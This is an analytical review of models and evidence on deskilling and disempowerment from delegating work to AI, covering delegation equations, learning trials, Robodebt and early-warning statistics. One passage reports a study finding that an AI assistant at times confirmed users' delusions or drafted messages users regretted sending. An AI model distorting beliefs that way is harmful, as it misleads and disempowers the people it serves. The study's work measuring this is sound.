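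Small differences at the start can therefore matter greatly. Take two people with skill 0.4, an AI with skill 0.5, and κ = 3. The boundary for them lies at about 24 per cent delegation. The one who starts at 20 per cent eventually becomes an expert who delegates nothing. The one who starts at 30 per cent also improves for a while, reaching a skill of about 0.43 at time 2, by which point delegation has passed 40 per cent. Skill then falls to 0.35 at time 5 and about 0.1 at time 10, when the AI does nearly everything. (Time is in the model's own units, which have no fixed length in weeks or years.)

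The high-skill state exists until the AI's skill reaches 1, but improvements in AI reduce the state's ecological resilience long before then. If an AI's skill is 0.95, a person with the same skill crosses the boundary by delegating more than about 3 per cent of tasks. As AI improves, experts also recover more slowly from a small rise in delegation, at the rate κ(1 − θₐ)², and this slowing might provide a warning.

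### Early gains and later losses

An AI that leads people towards low skill can improve their results for a long time first. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with skill 0.4 and delegates 30 per cent of tasks to an AI with skill 0.8, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3 as before. The last column shows the error of an identical person who never uses AI.

| Time | Own skill | Delegation | Error with AI | Error of the person without AI |
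|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 52% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.15 | over 99% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.06 | nearly 100% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The AI user does better than the person who keeps practising until almost time 5, apart from a near tie around time 2. Researchers who ended a trial at time 3 would correctly conclude that AI improved the work, but they would miss the fall in the user's own skill from 0.40 to 0.26 unless they also tested people without AI. By time 10, the person who kept practising makes far smaller errors than the AI, while the AI user can do no better than the AI.

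Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage always ends by the time the person without AI would have matched the AI. For someone starting at a skill of 0.4, that time is 0.7 if the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 if it is 0.8, and 10.9 if it is 0.9. Better AI therefore makes delegation look beneficial for longer, and it also makes the low-skill outcome more likely.

This result depends on the model's optimistic assumption that anyone who practises long enough reaches a skill of 1, which no AI can exceed. If an AI outperformed the best human expert, delegation would permanently improve the work. The person's skill would still disappear, but there would be no rise in errors to show it. That case is closer to gradual disempowerment, and it makes output a poor measure of what people have lost.

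### Do the two outcomes survive other assumptions?

The equations describe how a simplified learner might behave, and Huang and Vishnoi do not present them as a calibrated model of real people. They check the main result by changing one assumption at a time, mostly in simulations. The model still produces two outcomes when the AI is better at some tasks than others, when feedback is noisy, when the person has two skills instead of one, or when errors count differently.

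The low-skill outcome is less severe if people learn by studying what the AI produces. If b is the strength of that learning and θₐ is the AI's skill, human skill under full delegation settles at bθₐ/(b + Δ) instead of zero. With b = Δ = 2 and θₐ = 0.8, it settles at 0.4. Whether the outcome is a disaster or a modest loss therefore depends on how strongly people learn from AI, which someone would have to measure. But this learning also pulls experts who are better than the AI down towards its level.

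The quality of AI work may also depend on its user. An experienced lawyer, for example, asks better questions and spots bad answers. Making the AI's performance depend partly on the user's skill moves the boundary but doesn't remove it. In the extreme case, where the AI is exactly as good as its user, nobody has a performance reason to delegate, and the feedback disappears.

The low-skill basin also grows when people overestimate an AI, because they delegate to it even when they would do better alone. It grows too if AI improves over time. The boundary then moves, so someone who was safely on the high-skill side can end up on the low-skill side without changing any habits.

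The model has not yet been tested on human data. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate its parameters from an invented dataset of four periods with 50 tasks each. In the first period, the imaginary person has skill 0.70 and delegates 20 per cent of tasks. The fitted boundary at that skill is below 10 per cent delegation, so the model predicts that the person will slide into dependence.

A sound test of the model would need to randomly select tasks that people must do without AI. If people chose the tasks themselves, they might keep only the easy ones, and their unaided work would overstate their skill. The results would count against the model if which side of the fitted boundary a person was on did not predict their later unaided performance, if early reliance on AI made no difference among people with equal initial skill, or if better AI did not lower the boundary.

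### A threshold in AI capability

The second model, from *The enrichment paradox* by the engineers Park, Kim and Han, leads to a more specific prediction. They conclude that human capability collapses abruptly when AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert performance. The title comes from a result in ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both the prey and their predators. The equations are

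dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, D is the delegation level and K is AI capability, all between 0 and 1. People learn at a rate set by α (alpha), but only on the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D. They forget at a rate set by β (beta), in proportion to both their capability and their delegation. Because learning otherwise depends on existing capability, the model includes a small number ε (epsilon), set at 0.01, that lets people relearn from nothing through education.

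In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person, with a sensitivity γ (gamma). It also grows through social pressure, which has strength δ (lower-case delta) and depends on the population's average delegation level, D̄. If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D, and delegation falls only when γ(H − K) is greater than δD. In the simulations γ and δ are both 0.5, so delegation falls only when the person's lead over the AI is larger than the delegation level. Someone with capability 0.9 who delegates 20 per cent of tasks would therefore delegate more to an AI with capability 0.75. The social pressure term is the closest either model comes to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

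To find the threshold, Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some randomness in how each person's capability and delegation changed. They ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K. Average capability at the end stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They define the threshold as the value of K at which this average falls most steeply.

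Park, Kim and Han found a steepest point in the curve for every set of parameters they tried, but this means little because almost any curve that falls unevenly has one. The size of the drop between K = 0.85 and K = 0.90 is more informative, though it doesn't show that the high-capability state disappears there. They acknowledge that in the equations without randomness, that state loses its stability only at K = 1. They attribute the lower threshold to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary between the two basins.

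The outcome also depends on where the population starts. Every simulated person began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10 per cent of tasks. With K = 0.9 and the baseline parameters, the equations without randomness lead from there to full dependence, but a population that starts with capability 0.95 and 2 per cent delegation keeps its skills with the same AI. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on the simulated people's starting values, and a more practised population would have a higher one. This matches Huang and Vishnoi's finding that as AI improves, the basin boundary moves past more starting points.

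The threshold also depends on "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do, which the simulations set at 70 per cent. Park, Kim and Han use scope to explain why calculators, which excel at a very narrow task, did no comparable damage. However, scope does not appear in the printed equations, so nobody could reproduce the threshold from those alone.

People who delegate one skill might use the time they save to develop another. In a version of the model that allows for this, with two skills, total capability rises slightly above its starting level if the AI is good at only one of them, but both skills collapse once the AI is good at both.

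### Do school test scores support the model?

Park, Kim and Han looked for support in PISA, a regular international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They could not determine the learning rate from the OECD average alone, so they used 102 scores from 15 countries. As a proxy for delegation, they used each country's internet adoption, which ranged from 2 per cent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 per cent in Sweden.

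The best fit has a learning rate of α = 0.013 and a forgetting rate of β = 0.004 a year, with a capability of 1 corresponding to 787 PISA points. It explains 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores, but much of that variation probably consists of lasting gaps between countries such as Finland and Indonesia, which any model could reproduce given each country's starting level.

Park, Kim and Han prefer their model to simpler ones because it uses only three parameters. They compare the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for each extra parameter, so lower is better. Their model scores 521, a set of straight lines 541 and exponential decay 547. The rival models' scores include a penalty for a separate baseline in each country. But Park, Kim and Han's model is a differential equation, which also needs a starting score for each country,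 and they leave these out of their count of three. Including the 15 starting scores would add about 69 to the model's BIC and put it last.

Even a closer fit would not be evidence for a threshold, because the fit leaves out the feedback that produces two stable outcomes. It uses only the first equation, with internet adoption replacing the second. When delegation is supplied from outside in this way, the first equation has a single stable outcome, as does Huang and Vishnoi's model when delegation is fixed.

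Internet adoption is also a weak stand-in for delegation, because pupils with internet access may use it to practise mathematics, avoid practising or watch videos. Many other things changed in the same years, and Park, Kim and Han accept that their analysis cannot establish a cause.

The PISA results published in September 2026 can be used to test the model on new data. In 2022, the OECD average of 472 corresponded to a capability of about 0.60. At the fitted forgetting rate, even complete delegation could lower the average by only about 5.6 points in three years. The average fell by 9 points, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Either the fitted rate is too low or something other than delegation contributed to the fall.

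The pattern across subjects and countries is also hard to explain by internet use. Average science scores in the OECD did not change between 2022 and 2025, although the same pupils had the same internet access. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that mathematics scores in the United States were essentially flat over those years. From 2015 to 2025, mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries and 8 points elsewhere, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. Technology could explain that gap, but so could many other differences between rich and poor countries.

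The evidence for the forgetting rates is also weak. Park, Kim and Han took one measured loss from each of several earlier studies of students, doctors, satellite navigation users and pilots, and calculated the rate that would produce it. For example, a 17 per cent loss after four sessions gives β = −ln(0.83)/4 ≈ 0.047 per session. Some rate will always fit a single measurement, so these calculations cannot show that the equation is right. Park, Kim and Han say that current evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the threshold or two stable outcomes, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

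### What should have happened since GPT-4?

Park, Kim and Han estimate K by dividing an AI's test scores by those of human experts, capping each ratio at 1, and averaging the results across four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 0.86, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 0.96. If the threshold is real and the measure is sound, human skills should have been heading for collapse for more than three years.

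How much skill loss should be visible by now depends on how quickly people forget the skill. Someone who delegated a task completely from March 2023 would have kept about 2 per cent of the skill by December 2026 at the forgetting rate fitted to doctors who perform colonoscopies (0.02 a week), but about 91 per cent at the rate fitted to airline pilots (0.002 a month).

School results don't show a collapse of that kind. By 2025, 46 per cent of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Mathematics scores fell by 9 points, which is serious because 20 points is roughly a year of learning, but they were already falling before chatbots were common. The results don't refute the model either, because using a chatbot every week is far from delegating all one's schoolwork.

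Medicine is a harder test for the model. GPT-4 matched the human benchmark on the medical licensing exam, which gives K = 1 for that field. At K = 1, the equations have no stable state in which people keep their capability, so doctors should have been moving towards complete delegation since 2023. Yet hospitals still rely on doctors to examine and treat patients. Exam scores may overstate what an AI can do on a ward, and Park, Kim and Han treat their ratios as upper bounds. Licensing rules, legal liability and patients' wishes may also limit delegation however well an AI performs. Unless these explanations can be separated, almost any observation is compatible with the model, because a defender can always say that the true K is lower or that the collapse will take longer.

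### Can lost skill return?

Park, Kim and Han describe dependence as practically irreversible. They argue that people who have lost a skill have nothing left to build on, so that a society which delegated for a decade might need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With delegation held at zero, it becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

The time needed to go from zero to half capability is then

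t = [1/(α(1 + ε))] · ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)].

With ε = 0.01, the recovery time is about 4.6/α, or about 92 time units at the baseline learning rate of 0.05. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, which is 1/(αε). That figure assumes learning stays as very slow as it is at the start, but in the equation learning speeds up as capability returns. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is much closer to 92.

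Recovery can be faster than the original loss. Capability takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under complete delegation with β = 0.03, and about 82 to return to 0.8 with no delegation.

In this model, skill loss therefore lasts only if delegation stays high. People who have lost a skill perform far worse than the AI, so under the second equation they move back towards full delegation whenever they are free to choose. They could relearn the skill but have no immediate reason to. Rules that require practice might therefore help, which they could not do if people had lost the ability to learn.

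Huang and Vishnoi's equations lead to a similar conclusion, and they also imply that restoring a skill takes longer when the AI is better. Suppose someone's skill has fallen to 0.05 and an employer then bans AI. With the same ability to learn in each case, the person would need about 8 time units of practice to match an AI with skill 0.8, about 25 to match one with skill 0.95 and about 106 to match one with skill 0.99. If the ban ended sooner, the AI would still be ahead and the temptation to delegate would return. A society restoring a skill this way would have to accept worse work until people caught up with the AI.

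Recovery could be harder in real institutions than in the model, where people can practise as soon as they stop delegating. A hospital whose experienced surgeons had all retired would also need teachers, training posts and patients willing to be treated by beginners. Park, Kim and Han represent all of these requirements with a single number, ε.

### Institutions, bargaining power and politics

In both models, the people whose skill is at stake decide how much to delegate, but at work an employer usually decides. If the employer sets a fixed share, Huang and Vishnoi's equations give one steady outcome and no threshold. If the employer keeps comparing staff with AI and moves work to whichever does better, the feedback between skill and delegation returns, and workers can no longer escape it by choosing to practise. Neither model includes dismissal or hiring. An employer can dismiss a whole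 team in a day, which removes its skill from the organisation much faster than forgetting would, and can restore that skill just as fast by hiring experts from elsewhere.

Both models also omit bargaining power. A translator could remain excellent but lose all leverage if publishers switched to machine translation. A minister may be unable to do a tax inspector's job and still have the power to change how inspectors work. The central mechanism in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that institutions stop needing people, which can happen without any loss of skill. A society could therefore be disempowered while staying on the high-skill side of both models.

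These equations leave out political action, such as voting, striking and passing laws. A crude way to include it is to suppose that people resist delegation more strongly as they lose skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's second equation, this means subtracting c(1 − θ) inside the square brackets, where c is the strength of resistance. Full dependence then stops being stable if c is greater than 1 − (1 − θₐ)², which is 0.75 for an AI with skill 0.5 and 0.96 for an AI with skill 0.8. Strong enough resistance would therefore pull people out of dependence, but the strength needed would rise with the AI's skill.

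But people may need leverage as well as a grievance to resist, and their leverage may shrink with their skill. If resistance is proportional to cθ(1 − θ) instead, it falls to zero when skill does, and full dependence stays stable however large c is. The chance of escape then depends on whether people keep a source of power, such as the vote, that does not rely on the skills they have lost.

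## Does delegating work to AI weaken people and institutions?

Both models assume that people lose skills they stop using. Researchers have tested how AI affects people's abilities in several randomised trials, mostly with students, and in one study of doctors. AI that simply supplies answers often leaves people worse at working alone, but some trials found that AI helped people learn. There is less evidence about institutions, and the clearest public-sector case involved much simpler technology than today's AI.

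Deskilling means losing a skill one already had, which differs from never learning it. A pupil whose chatbot does all the algebra homework may never learn algebra, and would then be just as unable to check the chatbot's answers as someone who had forgotten it. Most trials measure this failure to learn, because it can appear within days, while an expert might keep an unused skill for years.

### Experienced doctors

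The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of 19 doctors before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From late 2021 the AI switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors had it only on some days. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

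The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, which nearly doubled the number of examinations in the study. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. But Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not rule out that busier doctors looked less carefully. The drop was largest at the centres with the highest initial detection rates, which may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

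Forgetting is a doubtful explanation, because the doctors kept practising: they did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations after the AI arrived, compared with 795 before. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was less than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance, whereas randomised trials of such tools have found that they raise detection by an average of about eight percentage points. Something that affected all the examinations, such as a change in patients or workload, may therefore account for part of the drop in unaided detection.

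Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change in effort, which can happen faster than a loss of ability. *The enrichment paradox* counts the whole drop in performance as forgetting when it estimates how quickly doctors lose skill.

Other evidence from colonoscopy gives some reason to doubt that AI weakens doctors' skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published objections, notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from this kind of AI, so it is less obvious that doctors would come to depend on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as reassuring.

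A stronger test would randomise when each team gets the AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial in which teams receive a checking tool in random order and researchers test how well they perform without it. Because some teams would have used the tool for months while others were still waiting for it, researchers could distinguish deskilling from a change in workload that affected every team.

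### Students and other learners

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, especially when researchers take the AI away before testing people. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports such a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent.

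In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students without AI, despite much better practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions worked.

Even brief use of AI can hurt people's performance once they lose access to it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in which adults solved problems for 10 to 15 minutes, some with GPT-5 and others alone. Those with GPT-5 then lost access to it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments with fractions, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. In the reading comprehension experiment,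 the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

Adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour, so these gaps probably reflect effort more than ability. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and in two of the three experiments the AI group skipped significantly more problems. Results also varied with how people had used the AI. In the second fractions experiment, participants who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. All had done about equally well at the start. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways from those who asked for hints.

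Two trials with more demanding material also suggest that help with a task doesn't necessarily lead to learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students in a mathematical proof course who got early access to AI help did better on homework but no better on an exam taken without AI. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than programmers without AI.

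Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without ordinary generative AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations (SD) higher on knowledge tests taken without it. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a class to just ahead of 60 per cent of it. The advantage lasted at least a week, though essay quality hardly changed. Reading an explanation can teach facts about a new topic, whereas copying the answer to a fraction problem teaches very little. The strength of this learning, b in Huang and Vishnoi's model, may therefore vary considerably between tasks.

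Trials that last a whole course also have conflicting results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) gave some classes at a large American university access to an AI tutor (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Final grades in those classes were 0.37 SD lower than in other sections of the same course, and participation in the online learning system was 0.90 SD lower, so the tutor may have displaced other ways of studying. The estimated losses were greater among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

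By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found that exam scores rose by 0.32 SD when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked. It also did not compare AI with no AI, since students in the other classes could use ordinary chatbots on their own.

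A well-designed AI tool may still produce only a small gain. *One Click Away* (2026) reports that an AI tutor set up to coach pupils instead of giving answers raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Guidance for users may matter as much as the software. Gallegos found that teaching university students to use a course assistant more like a tutor raised their final-exam scores by 0.21 SD.

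| Study | Design and sample | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison of 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors | Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) | Patients and workload also changed |
| Bastani and colleagues | Randomised trial, nearly 1,000 school students | Exam scores 17% lower after use of ordinary GPT-4 | Only four practice sessions of 90 minutes |
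| Liu, Christian and colleagues | Three randomised experiments, 1,222 adults | 6 to 17 percentage points fewer problems solved | Immediate test, with little reason to try hard |
| Contractor and Reyes | Randomised experiment with undergraduates | Test scores 0.27 SD higher, with the gain lasting a week | A single unfamiliar topic |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Randomised trial, 2,379 students and 30 instructors | Grades 0.37 SD lower within the same course | Grades are not a direct test of unaided skill |
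| Li and colleagues | Randomised trial by class, 7,200 students | Exam scores 0.32 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) | Excluded some classes under a rule added after the trial began |

None of these studies lasted long enough to test the delegation models' prediction that adults lose established skills over years of delegation.

### Conversations with AI

People can keep a skill and still lose control over what they believe or do. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, describes a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

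By this definition, deskilling is not necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want. People can also lose some influence over a decision without losing any skill. For example, someone who is able to write to the local council might let an AI draft the letter and send it even though it misstates their view.

Sharma and his co-authors used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. The ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. The most common severe form was a potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate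 or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their values, such as by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

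The trend is harder to interpret. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the topics where such conversations were most common, so a change in what people discussed cannot explain the whole increase. Users may have come to trust AI more or disclose more about their problems. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed, since better models make fewer simple errors for people to complain about.

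Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, which is concerning if developers train AI to earn good ratings. But Sharma and his co-authors tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training, and its scores neither strongly favoured nor disfavoured disempowering responses.

The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. The AI's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. More importantly, the study does not measure gradual disempowerment. Its authors, two of whom also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe that process as more permanent and structural, because people shut out of institutions have fewer ways to act on their values. A citizen with accurate beliefs and firm values could score perfectly on the conversational measure and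 still have no influence over the state.

### Public services and other organisations

To tell whether an organisation has lost capacity by delegating work to software, researchers would need to compare what it could do without the software before and after. Such comparisons are rare. Studies of individual users are a poor substitute because organisations also lose skills when people leave.

Research on schools shows that when staff delegate work to AI, it can harm the people they serve. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which some teachers got an AI teaching assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and the students of teachers who were already weaker also scored lower on final exams. The trial tested teaching with AI, so it doesn't show whether the teachers became worse at teaching without it.

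Organisations also rely on staff to catch the AI's mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI wears down the skills and attention that supervision requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. AI agents carry out many steps on their own and produce more material than anyone can review. People who must approve one request after another also stop paying close attention.

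If this is right, rules that require a human overseer, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, could give less protection the longer an organisation uses AI. Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes part of the data used to train later systems. But their position paper reports no new experiment and relies partly on research about earlier automation. Whether the effect is as strong in an office that supervises AI agents remains to be measured.

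Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automation can reduce people's influence without anyone losing a skill. It ran nationally from 2016 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not AI, to look for welfare overpayments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches before demanding money, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove that they did not owe it.

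The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging would not comply with the law, yet the scheme went ahead. Keeping skilled staff is therefore not enough to preserve human influence if decision-makers can ignore them. Robodebt is weaker evidence that automation erodes institutional capacity, because ministers and officials chose to remove the checks and there is no measurement in this case of what staff could do before and after the scheme began.

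### Recovery

The AI studies provide almost no evidence on whether lost skill returns. Budzyń and colleagues stopped measuring three months after the AI was introduced and never tested the doctors after a long period without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people within minutes and acknowledge not knowing whether the effect lasts hours or days. They cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses after undergraduates used AI for coursework, which suggests that gaps in learning don't close on their own with time. Contractor and Reyes did test people twice, but they found a gain in learning that lasted, so their study can't show whether lost skill returns.

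*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, argues that deskilling is straightforward to treat in principle because teachers can restore the practice that AI displaced. The delegation models also assume this, without testing it.

A test of recovery could also show why the detection rate fell. Suppose the Polish centres switched the AI off for several months. If the doctors had only become less attentive, their detection rate should recover within days or weeks. If they had lost ability, the rate would probably take longer to recover, rising gradually as they practised. If the original drop came from a change in patients, switching off the AI would not change the rate.

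Institutions have occasionally revived skills that earlier automation had replaced. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation once GPS was in wide use, then resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack GPS. The Academy could require the training even though GPS was easier to use, but a firm competing on cost might not be able to do the same. The decision shows that an organisation can restore training, but it doesn't show how well its officers now navigate by the stars.

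People regain lost influence differently from lost skills. Those whom Robodebt had wrongly billed needed someone with the power to overrule the agency, not retraining. After legal challenges, the government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission published its findings in 2023. Although the error was simple, correcting it took years and depended on courts, lawyers and journalists outside the agency. If those outside checks had stopped working, an agency could keep all its experts and still be impossible to correct.

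## How do early-warning signals work, and how often are they right?

As a system approaches a critical transition, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down. An early-warning signal is a statistic, such as rising variance, that they use to infer the slowing without knowing the system's equations. The signals have worked in controlled experiments, but on ordinary field records they have often done little better than chance. Some collapses are not critical transitions and involve no slowing, and many records are too short or too noisy to show it.

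### Why recovery slows

The cubic model, dx/dt = r + x − x³, shows how the slowing arises. Suppose the system is at rest in its upper state, x\*, when a small shock moves it by a distance u. Putting x = x\* + u into the equation, and ignoring u² and u³ because they are tiny when u is small, gives

du/dt = (1 − 3x\*²) · u.

The disturbance therefore shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ (lambda) = 3x\*² − 1 is the recovery rate. When r = 0, the resting state is 1 and the recovery rate is 2. As r falls, the resting state falls too, and the recovery rate reaches zero at x\* ≈ 0.577, where the upper state disappears.

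Ecologists can rarely disturb a whole lake and time its recovery, but storms and other random shocks disturb it constantly. When the lake recovers slowly, less of each shock's effect fades between observations, so each observation is more like the one before. For small shocks of constant strength σ and a recovery rate λ, the correlation between observations one time unit apart, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−λ). Slow recovery also lets the effects of shocks accumulate, which raises the variance around the resting state, given by σ²/(2λ).

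| Driver r | Resting state | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance (r = 0 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The warning becomes clear only near the threshold, so a manager who waits for a clear signal has little room left to act. At r = −0.3, the driver has already covered 78 per cent of the distance from 0 to the threshold, but autocorrelation has risen only to 0.43.

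Autocorrelation depends only on the recovery rate, but variance also depends on the strength of the shocks, σ. If σ doubles, variance quadruples even though the system is as stable as before. A rise in variance alone is therefore weaker evidence of slowing than a rise in both.

Even a real rise in both variance and autocorrelation can mislead. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, point out that these signals can also precede non-catastrophic changes, so they don't show what kind of change is coming. In some models, recovery speeds up before a shift, which can happen when the basin of attraction gets narrower instead of shallower. Variance and autocorrelation then fall as the danger grows.

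### Finding the signal in a record

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used a typical version of the method. Their data were yearly counts of trees that Pueblo farmers in what is now the south-western United States had felled for building. The method has five steps:

1. End the record just before the collapse, so that the collapse itself cannot create the signal.
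2. Subtract a smoothed curve from the data to remove long-term trends.
3. Calculate the autocorrelation and standard deviation of what remains in a 60-year window, then move the window forward a year at a time and repeat.
4. Measure how consistently each statistic rises, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower.
5. Generate 1,000 artificial records with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations, and count how often they produce an equally high tau by chance.

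Suppose four successive windows give autocorrelations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In practice, neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 years, so the autocorrelation changes smoothly and can drift upwards for decades by chance, and the artificial records show how often that happens.

The results depend on how often observers measure the system. If they sampled the cubic model only once every ten time units, the three autocorrelations in the table would be about 0, 0 and 0.15, and most of the warning would vanish. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) note in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* that many monitoring programmes deliberately space out their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which removes the information the method needs.

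The number of observations also matters. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ (rho) estimated from n observations is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). With 20 observations in each of two separate windows, the difference between autocorrelations of 0.14 and 0.43 is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. With 200 in each, the difference is three times its standard error.

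### Collapses that may come without warning

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways in which a system can leave its current state. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slowly changing driver removes the state, as in the cubic model. Early-warning signals are designed for this case. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push the system out of a state that still exists. In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes too fast for the system to keep up.

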